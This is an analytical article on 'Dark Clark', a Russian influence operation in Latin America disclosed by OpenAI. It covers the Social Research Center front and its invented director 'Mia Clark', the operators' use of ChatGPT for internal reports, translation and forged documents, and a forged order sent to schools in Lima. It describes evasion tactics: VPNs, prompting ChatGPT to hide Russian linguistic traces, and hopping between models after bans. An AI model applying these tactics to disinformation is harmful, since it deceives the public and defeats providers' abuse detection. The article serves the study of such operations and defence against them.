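# Dark Clark and the Social Research Center: a Russian false-front operation in Latin America

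## What OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

Dark Clark is OpenAI's name for a Russia-based influence operation in Latin America. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of the people behind it. OpenAI said the operators forged messages from public officials and spread false stories about Ukraine and about politics in Argentina, Bolivia and other countries. They also appear to have controlled a research platform, the Social Research Center (SRC), whose employees in the region apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operation is named after "Mia Clark", the false identity the operators used with those employees.

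Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from one document, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Journalists and analysts have summarised it at length, and traces of some of the events it describes had already appeared in the Latin American and Polish press. But much of what OpenAI knows about the operators' successes comes from the operators themselves, who were writing to impress a superior, so the source of almost every statement about Dark Clark matters.

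### Influence operations and false fronts

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) defines it in almost the same way, but says the actors may be hiding their intentions as well as their identity. In a case OpenAI described in a separate report, the operators invented online personas, some of them Chinese immigrants and some supposedly living in the United States, and used them to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the United States. Plenty of real people hold such opinions, but the operation was deceptive because the people voicing them were invented.

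A false front is an organisation or person presented as independent but secretly controlled by an influence operation. The International Burke Institute, the subject of OpenAI's August report, seems to have been one. OpenAI had found accounts in Russia using ChatGPT to promote it. The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel, and its website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as affiliates. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. SRC was also a false front, though its employees were real people doing real research.

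### The accounts and the bans

The October report covers two clusters of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The operators of the Iranian cluster, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", pitched articles to editors under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI's account of the Russian operation has five headings: the actor, the internal reporting, the "research platform", the creation of fakes, and the impact.

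The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI does not offer its models there, so they connected through VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere so that the user appears to be there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), a news story for the cybersecurity outlet The Record, reports both the use of Russian and the use of VPNs. Neither proves where the operators were, because millions of people outside Russia write in Russian and a VPN hides a user's location. OpenAI presumably had other account data to go on, but the press accounts of its report do not describe it.

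OpenAI said the accounts came from Russia but did not firmly attribute them to any organisation. It pointed to possible links with Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisations.

Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, lists Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru among the targets, along with other Latin American countries. According to OpenAI, most of the activity appeared intended to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. A forged order for Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine fits that aim. Some of the activity appeared intended to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators claimed credit for a false story, unrelated to Ukraine, that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for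 his dogs. OpenAI inferred both aims from what the operators did and described them cautiously.

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information about both the Russian and the Iranian case with what it called the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a news article that quotes the report extensively. Bot Mutiny does not name the authorities or their countries.

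A ban like this takes a tool away from the operators, but it does not close SRC, retract planted articles or reveal to unwitting employees who has been paying them. The operators could also open new accounts or switch to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a year earlier, describes an operation of likely Russian origin that had resumed after an earlier disruption. Its operators were using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models.

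### What an AI company can see

A company that runs a chatbot can read the prompts (whatever the user types or uploads) and the outputs (whatever the model returns). It also has account data, such as when someone logs in and from which network address. These records give a good picture of one part of an operator's working day.

OpenAI's logs are a poor record of the rest of the operation. Once a user copies a text out of the chat window, the company cannot tell from its logs whether anyone published it or how many people read it. The logs also don't include work that the operators did by hand or with another model. Even the prompts can be misleading, because a request to translate a letter about a school event looks much the same whether it comes from a teacher or a forger. Usually only the surrounding requests distinguish the two.

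For everything else, the company has to look outside its own systems. To learn whether a story ran, its investigators search the press and social media for matching text. To gauge the size of the audience, they can use view counts, pickup by other outlets, and reactions such as fact-checks or official denials. Real identities are the hardest to establish, because personas and VPNs hide the people using them. In the Dark Clark case, OpenAI could read reports addressed to a superior but did not know who the superior was.

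The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, which gave OpenAI an unusual view of their activity. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI saw them draft internal reports on campaigns they said they had carried out elsewhere, but did not see them use its models to create campaign content. OpenAI had seen this before, when the accounts behind the immigrant personas asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports and thereby disclosed some of their security precautions. Such reports can reveal operations that OpenAI would otherwise never have connected with its users, but the operators are assessing their own work and have a reason to exaggerate.

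### Logs, public traces and claims

The findings in the October report vary in strength. Some come directly from OpenAI's logs, some from comparing the logs with public material, and some only from the operators' claims.

The logs are good evidence of what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. They show that the operators translated and edited materials, wrote internal reports, and created fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk mentions the fake documents and scripts, which must be among the minority of cases where ChatGPT helped make campaign content. The operators also asked repeatedly about Politology and about Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary group. *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news item from BlackSeaNews, reports that they even asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own work. OpenAI did not have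 to rely on the operators' word for any of this, but no one outside the company holds the records, so others have to trust its account.

More people can check the public material. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles that SRC had published. It found that some of the forged documents and recordings had circulated online, and that at least some of the false claims had spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Several of these episodes were on record before anyone linked them to Moscow. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, describes campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. Public material can prove that a story or forgery existed, but not who made it.

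The operators told their superior that schools had obeyed forged instructions, that they had placed stories in newspapers, and that they were responsible for events such as anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for things they had nothing to do with, and it warned readers not to take their claims of impact at face value.

The case of the forged school order in Peru combines these strands. In an internal report, the operators wrote that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address, purportedly from the regional education directorate in Lima, to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The report is in OpenAI's logs, so there is little doubt that the operators wrote it. OpenAI then found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction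 from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But Lautman attributes the claims that some schools complied and sent back photographs, and that the operators had arranged the press coverage, to the operators' reports alone.

Someone who had only read the newspapers could have written parts of that internal report. BlackSeaNews reports independently that the fraud came to light after the Ukrainian embassy made an official enquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. So the forged order existed, even if the operators' own account is unreliable. This does not show that they sent it, but OpenAI evidently believes they did, since it calls the order "the Russian fake". The press accounts do not give the dates of the prompts, which would help to settle the question. If the internal report described the forgery before the ministry's warning, that would be hard to explain without inside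 knowledge.

Retellings soon blur these distinctions. Lautman mostly keeps them, but her opening paragraph states as fact that the operatives tricked schools into holding events, and she says only later that the source is the operatives' own reporting. BlackSeaNews goes further and names Politology as the organisation that ran the campaign, which OpenAI did not do.

### Timeline

Neither Antoniuk nor Lautman says when SRC was founded or when it published its first article. Its more than 60 articles, many of them original research, suggest only that it had been operating for some time before October 2026. The earliest dated act that the operators claimed is the Peruvian forgery of May. Ecuadorian schools received a similar forged order, but BlackSeaNews doesn't date it. The table also includes two investigations of Politology, which were not about Dark Clark but bear on who may have been behind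 it.

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Forbidden Stories, a journalists' consortium, and its partners report that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) has taken over Politology | Independent investigation using leaked documents, as summarised by Lautman |
| 21 May | Peruvian schools receive the forged order | The operators claimed a forgery in May; the exact day comes from BlackSeaNews |
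| July | The research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner reports that Politology has been paying for ChatGPT and Claude, a rival chatbot | Independent investigation using invoices; it did not establish a link to the Dark Clark accounts (Lautman) |
| About late July | The Peruvian fraud becomes public after the embassy's enquiry and the ministry's warning | Public statements, as relayed by BlackSeaNews |
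| 25 August | OpenAI reports that it has banned the Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute | OpenAI, on its own enforcement |
| 8 October | OpenAI publishes the Dark Clark report and announces the bans | OpenAI, on its own enforcement |
| 10 November | Ukrainian media are still relaying the findings, with details of the Peruvian and Ecuadorian school cases | Third-hand coverage in BlackSeaNews |

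If the date of 21 May is right, it took about two months for the public to learn that the Peruvian order was a forgery, and twenty weeks for OpenAI to publicly tie it to operators in Russia. Any newspaper that ran the story in the first two months had no official warning.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It placed Dark Clark in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. OpenAI found little new in the methods of the Russian and Iranian operations, which it said "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

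The November coverage contains no new disclosure from OpenAI. BlackSeaNews took its item from GuildHall, which cited Secpost. The BlackSeaNews dates for the Peruvian case are useful, but they were relayed through several outlets, and at some point in the retelling a possible connection to Politology was stated as fact.

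## How the Social Research Center worked

The Social Research Center described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on relations between India and the region, according to Antoniuk. Nothing in that description points to Russia or Ukraine. Communities of Indian descent are large in Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago, but small in Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru, where the operators spread their false stories. Few people in those four countries would have looked for a website on the subject or known enough to question it.

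Johnson (2026) calls SRC a "supposed" think tank in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, a story for the cybersecurity outlet CyberScoop. Antoniuk calls it a fake research organisation, but Lautman writes that it appeared to be a functioning one, with actual researchers doing legitimate work. Lautman's description fits the known facts better. SRC had staff, paid them and published their work, which is most of what a small research institute does, but it hid who was in charge.

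### Mia Clark

Johnson reports that the operators presented Mia Clark as the head of SRC. Lautman says they used the name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work.

Johnson describes Mia Clark as a "fake AI persona", which might mean that the operators generated a portrait with AI or wrote her messages with ChatGPT. Antoniuk and Lautman mention only a false identity. The operators did use ChatGPT to translate and edit, which would help someone writing in Russian to manage staff in Latin America. But the deception doesn't depend on AI. Many people now work for managers they have never met, and an email account and a regular salary would do much to make a fake manager believable.

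An invented director has some advantages over a real one. The operators would have had to deceive a real director or share the secret, and that person could later have talked to a journalist or the police. Several operators can also share an invented name and pass it on when one leaves. But relying on a single identity is also a weakness, because an employee who discovered that Mia Clark did not exist would have had reason to doubt everything else about SRC.

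### Signs of control

OpenAI concluded that the operators probably ran SRC, rather than just working for it or watching it. It based this on the operators' internal reports, which, according to Johnson, covered wage scales for SRC's employees and decisions about whom to hire and fire.

The operators wrote about the institute's pay and about which researchers to fire, so it is reasonable to infer that they ran it. An outsider monitoring the institute might summarise its articles but would have no say in what it paid, and an ordinary researcher does not usually decide which colleagues to fire. The operators did claim credit for events they had nothing to do with, and they might have claimed somebody else's institute in the same way. But staffing costs would do little to impress a superior compared with newspaper coverage or embarrassed ministers, and people report them because they have to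 account for the money.

Even so, OpenAI says only that the operators "appear" to have controlled SRC, and all the evidence Johnson describes comes from the operators' side. Payment records would be much stronger evidence. Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in 2022, and sanctions have cut many Russian banks off from the main international payment-messaging system. Anyone paying salaries in Latin America from Russia would probably have needed a company, a person or a cryptocurrency account outside Russia. Tracing that intermediary might also reveal who was funding SRC.

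Sources differ on whether the operators created SRC or only controlled it. Antoniuk writes that they set it up, and BlackSeaNews says they created it to hide and expand the operation. Bot Mutiny, which stays closer to OpenAI's wording, says only that they appear to have controlled it through Mia Clark. They may well have founded it, since a research platform with an invented head is unlikely to have started out as a genuine one. But the discussions of wages and hiring are evidence of how they ran SRC, not of who founded it.

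### Staff, pay and output

The wage scales suggest that SRC had something like a regular staff, since an operation that bought articles from freelancers would have needed at most a fixed price per article. The scales also imply that the operators paid people differently according to rank, country or type of work. The operators discussed firing people too, which suggests that they cared about the quality of the work, or at least about whether it was delivered. Neither Johnson nor Lautman says how many employees there were, which countries they lived in or how much they earned.

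The employees' assignments are known only in outline. Lautman says the operators directed the work, and OpenAI mentions "research tasks", but the press accounts don't quote any assignments or give article titles. SRC's stated subject suggests what the work may have involved. A study of a diaspora can draw on census figures and old newspapers, but it often also requires interviews with business owners, community association leaders and embassy staff. Work on relations between India and the region would cover trade, investment and diplomatic visits. A researcher could do all of this honestly, and some of it would produce names and contacts as well as articles.

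OpenAI found more than 60 articles that SRC had published. Johnson quotes OpenAI as saying that "a majority" of SRC's content appears to have been original work by its "co-opted staff". Antoniuk takes this to mean that employees, not an AI model, had done much of the work, while Lautman contrasts it with recycled propaganda. Whether people wrote the articles is harder to check than whether the articles were copied, because OpenAI can search its own logs for text that ChatGPT wrote, but not other companies' logs. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined from the International Burke Institute were copies of work published elsewhere. Johnson reports no comparable count for SRC.

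A "majority" could mean anything from just over half of the articles to nearly all of them. If it was just over half, around 30 articles came from somewhere else, and the operators might have written them, copied them or generated them with AI. Those articles would be the first place to look for propaganda on SRC's pages.

OpenAI found that SRC's work was original, but original work can still be slanted. The employees may have reported exactly what they found, while the operators decided which questions to ask and which answers to publish. A researcher told to study only the benefits of Indian investment, for example, could write accurate articles that together misled readers. Nothing in the press accounts indicates that this happened at SRC.

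### What the employees knew

OpenAI says in a statement quoted by Antoniuk that the available evidence suggests the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research "in good faith".

The best reason to believe that the employees did not know whom they worked for is that the operators invented a manager, Mia Clark, to deal with them. The operators would hardly have needed her if the employees had known. The subject of the research also suggests this, because an honest person could take a job studying the Indian diaspora without being alarmed.

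According to The Record, citing the U.S. State Department, an earlier Russian campaign in Latin America generally hired unwitting editorial staff, including journalists and public opinion leaders, to review and edit content created in Russia and then publish it in local media. The campaign's main themes, according to the U.S. State Department (2023), were that Russia's war against Ukraine was just and that Latin Americans could join Russia in defeating neocolonialism. Staff who handled such texts every day could at least wonder where they came from, but SRC's employees were apparently writing their own articles about India, so they had much less reason to be suspicious.

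OpenAI took a position on what SRC's employees knew, going further than it had with the Burke Institute. Presumably the internal reports contained something about what the operators had told their staff. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but said it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

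OpenAI cannot rule out every alternative. An employee who became suspicious but kept quiet would leave no trace in ChatGPT's logs. A local coordinator who knew the truth would also leave no trace if the operators dealt with that person through another app and never mentioned it to ChatGPT. Some employees may have guessed that the money was foreign but not that it was Russian. Operators writing to a superior also had a reason to report that their cover was intact even if it was not. These possibilities are not evidence against the employees, and a byline on an SRC article does not indicate complicity.

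### Whether SRC carried the hostile stories

Johnson writes that the operators used SRC "to seed propaganda in news reporting". OpenAI similarly writes, in its one-line summary of its report, that the Russian and Iranian operations used "false-front journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messaging". Taken literally, both statements would mean that SRC was used to spread the attacks on Ukraine.

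Schools received the forged orders as messages in the name of education authorities. A false claim that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine appeared in a TikTok video, and other stories circulated as fake audio recordings. The press coverage the operators boasted of was in other people's publications. Neither Johnson nor Lautman connects any of these stories to an article on SRC's site or to one of its employees.

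The phrase about seeding propaganda is also the reporter Johnson's wording, not a quotation from OpenAI. OpenAI's summary describes two operations in one sentence, but the body of its report covers the research platform and the fakes under separate headings. SRC therefore seems to have run alongside the hostile stories without publishing them, though a few of its articles could be exceptions. The Burke Institute, by contrast, published its pro-Russian "sovereignty index" under its own name.

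### What the front was for

If SRC did not spread the propaganda, it is hard to see why the operators would pay people to study Indian communities in Latin America. Johnson quotes OpenAI as calling SRC "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted in two and a half years, but none of the press accounts includes an explanation from OpenAI of what the operators hoped to gain.

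SRC gave the operators something to show their superior. They described it in their internal reports, and they could count its employees and published articles. Unlike many of the operators' other claimed achievements, these were real. That probably helped keep SRC going, but it is less convincing as the reason SRC was set up. Somebody had to approve the salaries before there was anything to report, and presumably wanted more for the money than articles about India.

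The operators may have been building credibility to use later. OpenAI proposed this explanation for the Burke Institute, which it considered significant more for its infrastructure than for its audience. It wrote that such a front can help to "manufacture authority" and create assets that the operators could expand over time. SRC would have been much better suited to this. An editor who checked the Burke Institute's articles would soon have found the originals, but SRC had real authors who had written dozens of articles of their own. After building a reputation on a harmless subject, the operators could have published one false study about Ukraine, or offered a broadcaster an expert with a record of honest work.

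This would explain why the operators spent so much on articles that did so little for them. But a reputation for studying Indian migration adds little credibility to a claim about the war in Ukraine. The name "Social Research Center" is broad enough that the operators could have moved on to other topics without changing it, though whether they meant to is conjecture. The press accounts don't describe them using SRC's reputation to support a false story.

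The employees themselves may also have been useful. They lived in the region and could call an official or a newspaper without arousing suspicion. Someone forging an order from an education authority needs to know who signs such orders and what they normally look like, and an employee could have found that out without knowing why. But the press accounts mention no assignment of this kind, and the evidence shows only that the operators had people in Latin America who followed their instructions.

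They also do not mention any intelligence gathering by SRC, although Russian organisations have recruited people in other countries for that purpose. Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado (2026), in the Forbidden Stories investigation of Politology, report that its network carried out intelligence missions using "counter-agents" recruited in the field. They also describe a team of seven Russian specialists who went to La Paz in July 2024 to help Bolivia's president at the time, Luis Arce, and whose methods included opinion polls. So at least one Russian network was interested in local knowledge and was working in a country that Dark Clark later targeted. But OpenAI has not established that Politology was behind Dark Clark, and the findings about "counter-agents" do not show that SRC's researchers did similar work. Publishing more than 60 articles would also be a roundabout way to collect information,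 unless the articles mainly served as an excuse for asking questions.

The choice of India may have served a purpose. India has stayed on good terms with Russia throughout the war, and articles about its cooperation with Latin America would fit the anti-colonial theme that the U.S. State Department described. They could appeal to readers who distrust the West without mentioning Russia. A platform on this subject would also give its staff a reason to approach Indian diplomats and businesspeople in the region. Both ideas are guesses. The best way to test the first would be to read the articles, and the best way to test the second would be to examine the employees' assignments.

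SRC may also have had little to do with Ukraine. OpenAI said that most of the operators' activity appeared aimed at damaging Ukraine's reputation, so the rest may have had other aims. People who answer to a superior can have more than one assignment, and the operators may have used the same ChatGPT accounts for all of theirs. BlackSeaNews does connect the two, saying that the operators created SRC to hide and expand the operation. But its account is third-hand and doesn't explain how a website about the Indian diaspora would conceal a forged email to a school in Lima.

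The theory that the center was building credibility for later use explains more than the alternatives do. It accounts for the money, the honest staff and the apparent absence of propaganda, and OpenAI had already seen operators in Russia promote a broadly similar institution. But this is still an argument from analogy. A single message from Mia Clark asking an employee to look into Ukraine, or to find an education official's contact details, would be better evidence.

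### After the exposure

The October press accounts appeared within two days of OpenAI's report, too early to show what would happen to SRC. BlackSeaNews, writing a month later, does not say whether SRC was still publishing or paying its staff. The publicity probably harmed SRC more than losing ChatGPT did, because anyone who searches for Mia Clark can now learn that the name is false.

Some employees may have learned from the news who had been paying them. Employees are best placed to say what SRC was for, since they received the assignments and may still have the messages and records of where their salaries came from.

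## What the operators used ChatGPT for

OpenAI learned about SRC's wages and staffing because the operators used ChatGPT to write up their work. They mainly used it to draft internal reports for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. They also used it to translate and edit, and less often to write fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings.

### Internal reports

The forged school order in Peru is the best-documented item in the internal reports and gives an idea of what the superior received. According to Lautman's summary, the reports covered the whole episode, from the email to the schools' responses and the press coverage. They also covered SRC's staff. The operators used the reports to take credit for stories and stunts in Argentina, and they inflated some of the results.

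The operators must have typed in or uploaded most of this information, because ChatGPT had no other source for it. A progress report requires details of the work done, whereas ChatGPT can write propaganda from little more than a topic and a point of view. The operators therefore gave OpenAI a description of their own operation, organised for a reader who needed to understand it.

Investigators learned much more from the internal reports than they would have from the propaganda alone. The reports attributed a forged order to schools in Lima and a false story about President Milei's dogs to the same people. The two differ in country, subject and format, so someone who came across both would have had little reason to connect them. The reports also covered the graffiti in Buenos Aires, which OpenAI would have been unlikely to find by searching for text that ChatGPT had written.

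The investigators could also use the reports to work out where to look. A claim that newspapers in two named countries covered a particular event is fairly easy to check, and OpenAI found the articles.

The operators trusted an American company with these reports even though they used VPNs to hide. They may have thought of report-writing as harmless office work, or expected OpenAI to look only for propaganda. ChatGPT was also unlikely to refuse, since a progress report usually contains nothing that a model would refuse to write. By contrast, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on a Chinese dissident.

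### Translation and editing

The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, but most people in the countries they targeted read Spanish. They would have needed translation both to manage their staff and to produce propaganda, and the press accounts do not say how much they used it for each.

One of OpenAI's main findings in Bot Mutiny is that in most cases it did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. This finding is hard to interpret because Bot Mutiny does not explain how OpenAI distinguished creating content from translating it. If an operator wrote a false story in Russian and had ChatGPT put it into Spanish, ChatGPT would have produced every word the public read, but an investigator could reasonably have counted the request as translation.

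Good translation also removes clues to a text's origin. When OpenAI investigated the International Burke Institute in August, it found an article on the institute's website that mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Svetofor is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname in Germany because of its parties' colours. An English or German speaker would be very unlikely to use the Russian word, so OpenAI concluded that the article had probably been machine-translated from a Slavic language. It said its models had not generated the institute's articles. The operators did use ChatGPT for social media comments, and they told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian.

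A current language model would rarely make the svetofor mistake, but an operator who uses ChatGPT to avoid it leaves the Russian original and any accompanying instructions on OpenAI's servers.

### Forged documents and audio scripts

The forgeries are the clearest cases of the operators using ChatGPT to help make campaign content. Antoniuk reports that they used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of these circulated online. A fake recording is meant to make listeners think they are hearing a private conversation or message.

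ChatGPT is useful to a forger who works in a foreign language. Official Spanish has set phrases that vary from country to country, and a local reader would notice mistakes. But a forged document must also look right, and somebody has to release it in a way that people will believe. Antoniuk does not say whether people read the scripts for the recordings aloud or software generated the voices. If software did, AI contributed more than the scripts to the recordings.

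ChatGPT makes the writing quicker and spares the operators from hiring a Spanish speaker who would then know about the forgery. They could have done all of this without AI. Soviet intelligence officers spread forged letters and government papers throughout the Cold War using translators and typewriters.

### Incidents to claim

The operators may also have asked ChatGPT for real incidents that they could present as their own work, but this is less certain than the other uses. Only BlackSeaNews reports these requests, at third hand, and Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny and Lautman do not mention them. Such requests would fit the operators' habit of taking credit for other people's work.

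If BlackSeaNews is right, the operators may have learned from ChatGPT about some of the "achievements" it then helped them write up, so an accurate detail in an internal report would be weaker evidence that they were involved. OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, can check whether an operator asked about an event before claiming it.

### Where the trail leaves ChatGPT

When an operator asks ChatGPT for the script of a fake recording, OpenAI has a record of both the request and the script. Somebody then has to turn the script into audio and post it, and OpenAI can link the script to a posted recording only by finding one that matches. OpenAI could not tell from the logs who made the recording or whose account first posted it, unless the operators mentioned this later.

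In the published evidence from OpenAI's logs, the first sign of the Peruvian order is the report that the operators wrote afterwards. Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny and Lautman do not say that the operators used ChatGPT to write the order or the email that carried it. The email, the school events that the operators claimed and the newspaper stories were all outside ChatGPT.

The only documented use of ChatGPT in the operation's best-known episode was to help describe the episode to the superior. An operator may also have used ChatGPT to translate the order into Spanish, or another company's model to write it.

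### How much AI added

OpenAI judged that AI made "some of the workflows easier" in an otherwise familiar kind of operation, and the known facts about Dark Clark support this modest assessment. The operators paid researchers, impersonated officials, and claimed to have placed stories in real newspapers. This work takes money and people, and Russian operations did it long before ChatGPT existed. Any operator could have written the internal reports without ChatGPT. Translation was probably the more valuable use, since someone who doesn't know Spanish can't do it without help.

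Some press accounts give AI a larger role. Antoniuk opens by presenting ChatGPT as the means by which both the Russian and Iranian campaigns spread their propaganda, then writes that the Russians used it to help run their campaign, "including by setting up" SRC. Nothing Antoniuk quotes from OpenAI supports the second claim, and the same story later attributes much of SRC's research to employees, not AI. Johnson's CyberScoop headline refers to Iran and Russia using "AI journalists, think tanks", although SRC was a think tank with human researchers.

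In the summary of *"Темная Кларк" Кремля. Как ИИ помогает России влиять на Западное полушарие*, an article for Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Дубровский says ChatGPT served as a "digital secretary", which fairly describes its main use. The same sentence says that Russia's special services created a fictitious spy, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any agency, and Mia Clark posed as the head of a research centre, not a spy.

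OpenAI is partly responsible for the confusion, because the title of its report calls both operations "AI-enabled". Someone who read only the title could easily conclude that the operations would have been impossible without AI.

OpenAI's assessment also warrants caution, because the company sells ChatGPT and benefits if people believe that it made little difference. OpenAI also cannot see what the operators did with other models. Still, it has readily said so when its models did produce the content. The Iranian half of the October report describes operators using ChatGPT to refine long English articles, almost 100 of which appeared in online outlets under false names. Bot Mutiny quotes Darren Linvill, co-director of a media forensics centre at Clemson University, as telling NPR that AI helped the Iranians produce language that "read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it.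 AI can evidently do more for an influence operation than it is known to have done for Dark Clark.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, has argued for years that the main challenge for influence operations is getting content in front of people in a credible way, rather than writing it. Michigan Public (2024) reported his view that AI increases the volume of content and improves translation but does not help with this challenge. Engadget's *Foreign propagandists continue using ChatGPT in influence campaigns* quotes him as later saying of other operations that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes". Engadget was still concerned, because cheaper and better AI should make such campaigns easier and more affordable to build.

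Dark Clark's operators tried to solve the distribution problem by impersonating authorities and getting stories into real news outlets, and ChatGPT's known contribution to that was small. Engadget's point about cost also applies. If a few people in Russia can handle correspondence, forgeries and reports for several countries without hiring translators, they can attempt more operations with the same budget. Nobody has published figures on how much time or money the operators saved.

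### Chinese operators' work reports

Other operators have also used ChatGPT for office work. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation called "Sneer Review", whose members used ChatGPT to write social media comments and do internal work, including a performance review.

The closest comparison is with two clusters of accounts, probably from China, described in OpenAI's June 2026 report. The first group, who had invented the Chinese immigrants, also posed as Americans complaining that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI thought they were probably part of a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The second group produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. Both groups used ChatGPT to edit their work reports.

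The reports from the first cluster, which was Chinese, mostly explained how the team planned to build believable accounts and keep them running. One analysed Facebook in detail, including how to stop it from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. These reports would help a platform recognise similar accounts. The Dark Clark reports, as far as the press accounts describe them, dealt more with results and staff, and they pointed investigators to particular events and to SRC.

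The Chinese operators also relied on ChatGPT for their public content, but OpenAI found that most of the posts it identified from the tariffs campaign drew little or no engagement. It placed that campaign in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale, while Dark Clark, whose operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, reached Category 5. Three clusters are too few to show that using AI for content is a mistake, and the operations differed in many other ways. But the comparison fits Nimmo's argument that distribution matters more.

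### What a ban stops

The ban stopped the operators from using their ChatGPT accounts to translate and edit text. To return, they would have to open new accounts without OpenAI recognising them. This is inconvenient, but the ban would have hurt them more if they had been using ChatGPT to write most of their propaganda.

SRC could continue operating without ChatGPT, as the Burke Institute did. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the institute's site was still publishing after OpenAI exposed it, and that the institute had issued an angry, unsigned statement disputing the French newspaper *Le Monde*'s coverage of the case.

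A ban also doesn't affect the operators' relations with the press. If they placed stories with newspapers, as they claimed, they still know which editors accepted them. Email providers and social networks can close the fake accounts they host, but each company has to find them and decide to act.

The operators can also use another company's model. In October 2025, OpenAI said that threat actors "hop between models". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had disrupted an influence operation linked to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published its findings, so a detailed public report can help other companies recognise the same people. Politology, the network with possible links to Dark Clark, has reportedly paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Some operators return to the same company after a ban. OpenAI's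 June 2025 report has a chapter on "recidivist" activity by STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that it had already banned once.

Open-weight models are even harder to police because anyone can download them and run them on a private computer, where no company can read the prompts or close the account. OpenAI had covered a Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). According to the company's June 2026 report, that strategy emphasises Chinese open-weight models. The two Chinese clusters used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI said it could not determine why.

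A ban also deprives investigators of a source of information. While the Dark Clark accounts were open, OpenAI could read what the operators told their superior. If the operators now write their reports themselves or with a downloaded model, OpenAI will not see them.

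## Forged school orders and false stories in Peru, Ecuador and Brazil

The forged order to schools in Lima survives in full because UGEL 06, one of the capital's seven local education offices, attached a copy when it warned school heads about the forgery. The warning, *Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR* (2026), is dated 20 July. UGEL 06 also attached a 17 July memorandum from the Regional Directorate of Education of Metropolitan Lima, which oversees UGEL 06 and which the forgers had impersonated.

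Peruvian officials confirm that the order existed but say they consider it false. They also say the Ukrainian embassy denied any part in it. They do not mention Russia; that link comes from OpenAI, which found an internal report in which the operators described the episode.

### The order of 12 May

The order is dated 12 May 2026 and bears the name of Marcos Saúl Tupayachi Cárdenas, the real head of the regional directorate. In it, the forgers told the heads of public and private schools to hold an activity on 21 May for the National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity, supposedly in coordination with the Ukrainian embassy. BlackSeaNews mistakenly gives 21 May as the day the schools received the order.

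The diversity day is probably real, although BlackSeaNews also calls it fictitious. The United Nations marks 21 May as the World Day for Cultural Diversity for Dialogue and Development, and the forgers put "for Dialogue and Development" in the title of their annex. The regional directorate disowned the order without questioning the day. A real day would also have suited the forgers better, since a head teacher could find it on a calendar.

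The activity was to last ten to fifteen minutes. Teachers had to print and display photographs of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and two dead nationalist leaders, Symon Petliura and Stepan Bandera. They then had to explain to the children what these men had contributed to Ukrainian culture and why modern Ukraine regarded them as heroes.

The forgers were much more demanding about the paperwork. Each school had to supply at least seven photographs, a video, and a report on its own letterhead giving the number of pupils, their grades, the time of the activity, and the name and post of the person responsible. Schools had to send everything by nine that evening to a Gmail account whose name contained the directorate's web domain, so a hurried reader might have taken it for a government address. The forgers promised a grant of US$15,000 to the three best schools.

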